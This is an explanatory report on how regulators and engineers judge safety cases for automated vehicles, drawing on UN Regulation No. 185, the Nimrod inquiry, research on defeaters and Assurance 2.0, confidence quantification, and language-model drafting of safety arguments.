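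The forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the rules rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities may also demand audits or more tests. This flexibility suits the technology because a fixed test would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could tune their software to pass it. But it also lets manufacturers set much of the standard they have to meet.

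The comparison with a careful driver shows how much. Under wording proposed for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also reproduces, manufacturers explain how they define this driver. They may use a model of a driver, a description of good behaviour or a combination, and no approach counts as better than another. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s²:

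```
Model driver who reacts in 0.75 s
  8.3 m before braking + 8.8 m braking  =  17.1 m
  stops in time

Model driver who reacts in 1.5 s
  16.7 m before braking + 8.8 m braking =  25.5 m
  hits the child at about 32 km/h
```

An automated car that hits the child at 25 km/h would do much worse than the first model driver but better than the second. The authority reviewing the safety case therefore has to judge the choice of model as well as how the car compares with it.

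Some of the rules also address weaknesses that accidents have exposed. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a system that needs a person to take over must first verify that the person is ready, and must stop the vehicle safely if nobody responds. Uber's test car in Tempe did not check whether its operator was ready. AUTOCRYPT sells vehicle security products, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

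The proposed guidance would make recorded data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, wherever the manufacturer stores the data. Investigators would then depend less on the company's own account. Cruise's reports, for example, left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Auditing the organisation

A safety management system is an organisation's standing set of processes for finding safety problems, deciding what to do about them and correcting them. For the campus shuttle, it would determine who hears about a near miss, who may take the shuttle out of service and who checks that a repair worked. Regulators can't examine every software update themselves, so they audit the safety management system for some assurance that the manufacturer will.

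Under the proposed guidance, an approval authority or its technical service would check that the manufacturer's safety policy covers principles and objectives, the risks at every stage of the system's life, and who is responsible for safety. The policy would also need to include evidence of commitment and describe how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety.

Such an audit can confirm that documents exist without finding out whether anyone follows them. A proposed change to the guidance would make this more likely. The earlier wording expected companies to actively develop and maintain competence through structured training, while the proposed wording concentrates on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. An auditor would have found the problem at Uber by asking how often supervisors watched the videos from inside the cars, but would have been satisfied after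 asking only for the phone policy.

Audits also have to rely on samples. If a safety case contains 500 claims, five of them false, an authority that checks 50 at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five. Authorities can improve these odds by concentrating on the claims the safety case most depends on, but this requires experts who can recognise those claims.

### When the regulation takes effect

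After the vote on Regulation No. 185 in June, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, that gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. A member can also announce that it won't apply the regulation from that date. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect roughly a month after the vote.

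Officials were still working on the guidance. The UN working party on automated vehicles submitted a version to the forum's November 2026 session. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, and covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence required.

Consistency matters because one authority's decision can open many markets. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a provision on approval authorities' competencies would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. If a manufacturer can choose where to apply, it has an incentive to pick a less demanding authority, and pedestrians in every other participating country then depend on that authority's review.

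### Who checks the evidence

| Rules | Who checks before release | What the check concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own criteria | Waymo's safety board | Each major release |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority or its technical service | Safety case and safety management system |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on the country | Safety case and safety management system |
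| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority, such as Germany's KBA | Documentation, performance requirements and tests |
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Existing vehicle standards |
| China's national rules | The industry ministry, which approves vehicle models | National requirements based on the global draft |

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. It sets performance requirements and tests, and manufacturers must provide documentation and demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants or other road users. The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to also bring the UN regulation into its approval system.

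Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can approve fully automated vehicles for small production runs. Its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* requires the manufacturer to pass an assessment and obtain a certificate for its safety management system before the KBA approves the vehicle.

In November 2026, Eriksson argued that European approval leaves uncertainties that somebody then has to manage on public roads. The requirement to monitor vehicles in service supports this view, because monitoring would be largely unnecessary if approval settled every question. The international motoring federation FIA made a milder point about the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

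Some uncertainty is unavoidable, so it matters who limits the public's exposure to it. Waymo sets its own mileage caps and can raise them. When a regulator approves a small production run, the regulator limits the number of vehicles, although a few hundred vehicles driving all day can still cover a great distance.

### The US and China

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. The law prohibits unreasonable risk, but a company can decide that it has met this test without first showing a regulator its safety case. In 2021, Waymo proposed that manufacturers should certify a detailed safety case themselves as a first step towards regulation, which would at least oblige every company to write one.

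Much federal work in 2026 aimed to remove regulatory obstacles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes relief for manufacturers and their continuing opportunities to influence legislation. In January, NHTSA asked which "vestigial" vehicle standards no longer serve a meaningful purpose. It has finished a study of how 81 existing standards could apply to automated vehicles, many of which have unusual designs. Removing an outdated standard can make a car without a steering wheel easier to sell, but it doesn't provide evidence that the car drives safely.

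NHTSA relies heavily on information collected after release. In 2026, it sought to renew its crash reporting rules for another three years and streamline them to focus on safety-critical information. This lowers the burden on companies, but a shorter report may leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

The US supported the global regulation but isn't obliged to copy it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, or tell the forum why it can't. In October 2026, NHTSA gave the UN's working group a paper listing potential chapters on a safety case and a safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the list also included emergency responders, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. These topics match the hazards that robotaxis revealed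 on American streets, but the list is still far from being a binding rule.

In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions to suit its regulatory system. Detailed requirements make it easier to compare manufacturers, because they all have to answer the same questions. They also fix more of the questions in advance, so a vehicle could meet every provision and still have a weakness that nobody anticipated when the rules were written.

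## Whether a safety argument can itself be trusted

Regulators who approve a vehicle because of its safety case need a way to tell a sound case from an unsound one. Approving an unsound one can kill people, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a crewed patrol aircraft. Its safety case had been complete for more than a year when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

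### The Nimrod's Hazard H73

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The safety case listed the fire hazard from this duct as Hazard H73, but three organisations failed to deal with it:

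| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Analysed the hazards | Left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Managed the work and dealt with the remaining hazards | Signed off BAE's work without checking it properly, then rated H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

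The criticism of the Nimrod safety case doesn't depend on the exact cause of the crash, because the analysts had listed a potentially catastrophic fire hazard that nobody had assessed properly. BAE Systems replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared.

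Anyone who read BAE's reports carefully could have seen that the Nimrod safety case was unfinished, so this failure differs from the hazards in earlier sections that nobody had thought of. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

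In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the people who flew and repaired the Nimrod took no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. He found similar problems in other military safety cases. Many were too long, they were written by consultants who might never have seen the equipment, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the content. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases. Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them short, writing them in-house with the help of operators and maintainers, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that writers would not start by assuming the equipment was safe.

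### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2016, dating from 2011), she proposes that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and start early enough for the designers to change it.

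Engineers could test the campus shuttle very differently depending on whether they have to show that it stops for pedestrians or make it hit somebody. For the first task, they might have a colleague walk across the crossing in clear view. For the second, they would soon think of parking a van beside the crossing to hide the colleague from the shuttle.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, also consider this objection credible, but they reject the related criticism that developers only write safety cases at the end of development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says that treating the task as paperwork is likely to produce late, biased safety cases, and argues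 that better practice doesn't require new notations or tools.

Leveson's alternative can improve a safety case but can't replace one. After engineers have searched for dangers and fixed what they found, somebody still has to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers. The reasons for that decision are a safety argument, and others can check them only if somebody writes them down.

### What studies of weak arguments have counted

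A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in a safety argument. *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types. If the claim is that the shuttle stops for pedestrians, a rebutting defeater could be a video of it failing to stop for one. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the test dummy having been easier to detect than a person. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows even if the evidence is sound, such as a mechanic having changed the brakes after the tests.

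Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues searched five databases for work from 2012 to 2023 and included 39 studies. They sorted the weaknesses in safety arguments into four groups: random variation, incomplete knowledge, complete ignorance of something relevant, and faulty reasoning. They also describe Greenwell and colleagues' (2006) catalogue of 33 typical fallacies in safety arguments, such as circular reasoning and leaving out key evidence. A reviewer can use such a catalogue as a checklist, but it doesn't show how common each mistake is.

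*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven categories. The team searched 20 years of literature and added their own arguments about small drones, which gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers sorted the defeaters independently. The examples here are based on the paper's.

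| Category | Reason to doubt that a drone is safe |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The only support for the claim is 100 earlier flights without trouble |
| Operating context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than planned |
| Evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the self-test to check the radio |
| Structure | One electrical fault disables several parts at once |
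| Attack | Somebody jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw confuses the obstacle detector |

The Nimrod team's reliance on 30 years of flying belongs in the first row. The last row is much less useful to a reviewer because it names a gap but not where to look for it.

The sample also provides little evidence of how often each defeater occurs. It contains only six arguments, and Gohar and colleagues excluded papers with no mention of defeaters, so the sample leaves out authors who never looked for any.

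The same group, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), later reviewed 46 papers in *Defeater Cards* and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. A card records who found the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how it was resolved, including any remaining risk and what should trigger another review. This would help a new engineer understand why a predecessor dismissed a doubt. A card would have helped less in the Nimrod case, because BAE's reports already marked H73 as open and the people who should have read them didn't.

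Both papers leave user studies to future work, so they don't show that reviewers find more flaws with the categories or the cards. A controlled test could plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many reviewers find. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as likely to be found as planted ones, there are about 16 in total and four remain. If real flaws are only half as likely to be found, there are about 32 and 20 remain. The test would depend on how realistic the planted flaws were, but it would give a regulator far more information than a statement that a review took place.

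### One claim and two reasons to doubt it

Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires writers to justify each step of a safety argument with a side claim that explains why the claims below it are enough. Writers must also look for defeaters as they develop the argument and record how they resolved each one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that writers must either answer a defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

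The battery of a delivery drone shows how this works. The claim and the two defeaters come from the examples by Gohar and colleagues, with invented numbers:

```
CLAIM       The battery has enough charge for the flight.
EVIDENCE    The monitor shows 80%.
            The flight uses 60% in calm air.

DEFEATER A  Unless the monitor is uncalibrated.
            It may read 15 points too high.
            Charge 65%, needed 60%:  enough

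DEFEATER B  Unless the wind is stronger than expected.
            Consumption may rise by a quarter.
            Charge 80%, needed 75%:  enough

A and B     Charge 65%, needed 75%:  not enough
```

An author who considered the defeaters separately could dismiss both, and the drone would still run out of power on a windy day with an inaccurate monitor. One solution is to calibrate the monitor every month, which might limit its error to 3 percentage points, and to block take-off when it reads below 78%. That threshold covers the 75% needed in strong wind plus the monitor's error. The evidence would be calibration records and measurements of how much charge the drone uses in wind.

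The answer can have defeaters of its own. A technician might sign the calibration record without doing the work, or the wind might be stronger than in any test. The operator could have somebody check a few monitors at random, and accept the risk of extreme wind if the drone flies only where it can land without hitting anyone.

Somebody eventually has to stop looking for more defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which Chen and colleagues describe as meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This is a demanding goal, but whether a safety argument meets it is a judgement, and people who want to finish a project may decide too early that it does.

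The rule would have stopped BAE and its customer from signing off the Nimrod safety case with hazard H73 still open. It might not have prevented the accident, because the Ministry's team eventually answered that the hazard was tolerable. Someone therefore has to check whether the answers are good, as well as whether they exist.

### Who should write the case and who should doubt it

Haddon-Cave wants the people who operate and maintain a machine to help write its safety case, because they know it best. Waymo instead keeps the people who write the case separate from the engineers. Favarò and colleagues say this separation helps identify defeaters that come from gaps in knowledge. The engineers then correct any mistakes the case makes about their methods. The two approaches are compatible if insiders supply the facts and others look for reasons to doubt the argument. Independence alone achieves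 little, since QinetiQ was independent of BAE but didn't read the reports.

Waymo checks its safety argument through what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. For each method, such as collision avoidance testing, Waymo argues that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. To be credible, the evidence has to come from rigorous work and cover the relevant situations. Waymo also assesses whether all the criteria together support the argument's main claim, and whether staff follow the documented processes.

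The written case is a table with columns for the argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. Favarò and colleagues added the last two in response to Leveson's criticism. In the counter-argument column, the case's writers state an alternative and why they rejected it. This makes them explain their choices, but it is a weaker check than looking for ways the claim could be false. For example, a writer could explain why track tests were better than simulation without asking whether both leave out children behind vans.

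*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo scores individual claims. One score reflects whether the company has specified a suitable process and another whether staff follow it. Waymo assesses the state of the evidence separately. Scoring the process apart from its use is helpful because a company can have a good rule that nobody enforces, like Uber's phone policy. The scores mainly guide internal improvements, and Schnelle and colleagues say the method is not conclusive on its own.

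The testing company TÜV SÜD has also audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo's statement in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme follows industry guidance on assessing safety cases. An outside audit is better than relying only on employees, but the statement describes an audit of processes, which Haddon-Cave found inadequate when nobody also examined the content.

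Methods for examining the content of a driverless vehicle's safety case are still underdeveloped, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). The paper proposes comparing the argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, and then assessing the quality of the evidence. The comparison can reveal a missing topic, but not one that the reviewed cases also omit.

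### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. They assign a degree of confidence to each claim at the bottom of the argument, then combine the figures on the way up. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose a claim is true only if all its sub-claims are true, and engineers are 95% confident in each sub-claim:

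| Rule | 3 sub-claims | 15 sub-claims | 15 sub-claims, one of them known to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, as if they were independent | 86% | 46% | 0% |
| Take the average | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Allow for any dependence between them | 85% to 95% | 25% to 95% | 0% |

Multiplication gives a lower total when the same argument is set out in more detail. An engineer who is 95% sure of each sub-claim gets 86% with three sub-claims but 46% after splitting them into 15, although the shuttle hasn't changed. Averaging avoids this, but if one of the 15 is certainly false, it still gives 89% confidence in the overall claim, which must then be false too. The last rule gives the correct limits, because the 15 doubts of 5% might overlap completely or not at all. But those limits are 25% and 95%, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to let the shuttle run.

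Researchers have proposed more sophisticated rules, including some that distinguish disbelief from ignorance. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and constructed counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible results. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would be trustworthy when used by working engineers. The proposals usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases, but a technique that gives a plausible result for one argument can still fail on another.

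The inputs are often rough guesses too. The software company BlackBerry QNX gives an example in which estimates such as "about 60%" produce a total with 11 decimal places. It also says numbers are useful because engineers can change one estimate and see how much the total changes. For the shuttle, this might show whether to spend another week testing the brakes or the camera.

None of these rules accounts for a sub-claim that nobody wrote down. The shuttle's original argument could have scored 99% on detection and braking without covering the case of a child hidden by a van. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) therefore calculate probabilities only once the argument is logically sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to assess remaining doubts.

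### Safety cases written by language models

Safety cases can be very long. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, mentions one for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 documents. Sivakumar had GPT-4 generate safety cases to see whether a language model could do some of the writing, and compared them with three published ones, including one for a lane management system. The drafts were close to the originals in meaning but only moderately accurate, and the model could give different answers to the same request.

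GPT-4 is several generations behind today's models, which can probably write much better drafts. The measure of success is a more lasting problem, because similarity to a published safety case shows that a draft resembles what an expert wrote, but not that its claims are true. For example, "The camera detects children at 12 metres" and "the camera detects children at 20 metres" are nearly identical sentences, but the shuttle may satisfy only one.

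Using AI models to draft safety cases could also make the documents longer and less likely to be read. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases that impressed people with their length but were too long to read, and a model can produce hundreds of pages in an afternoon. Longer reports would not have helped the Nimrod's reviewers if they didn't read the ones BAE gave them.

A model may be more useful for criticising a safety argument than for writing one, because engineers can check each doubt it raises and discard the bad ones. Gohar and colleagues report that models have shown promise in finding defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, but that the work so far covers only certain types of defeater and the models sometimes invent things. They suggest giving a model their seven categories of defeater as a guide. If a developer uses the same model to write the argument and criticise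 it, the model will probably miss some of the same flaws both times.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has settled whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that supporters claim many benefits, while critics question whether the work is worth its cost or even suspect it does harm. They add that one could ask the same questions about any safety activity.

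Leveson has argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison can't show that safety cases cause accidents, because dangerous industries have more reason to adopt them. Favarò and colleagues point out that industries often turned to this kind of argument after a disaster. Suppose an industry introduces safety cases and cuts its deaths from 20 to 12 a year per 100,000 workers. It would still look more than twice as dangerous as an industry that never had more than five and never needed safety cases.

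A comparison of similar companies would be fairer, but major accidents are too rare for a small study to reliably show a difference. If ten operators without safety cases each had a major accident every 20 years on average, and safety cases halved that rate for ten others, the first group would average five accidents over ten years and the second 2.5. There would still be a 23% chance that the second group had at least as many accidents as the first.

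Researchers could learn more quickly by counting how many dangerous flaws engineers find while writing a safety case, how many of these lead to a design change, and how many an ordinary hazard analysis had already found. For the shuttle, they would record whether somebody thought of the parked van because they had to defend the claim about the crossing, and whether the operator then slowed the shuttle down.
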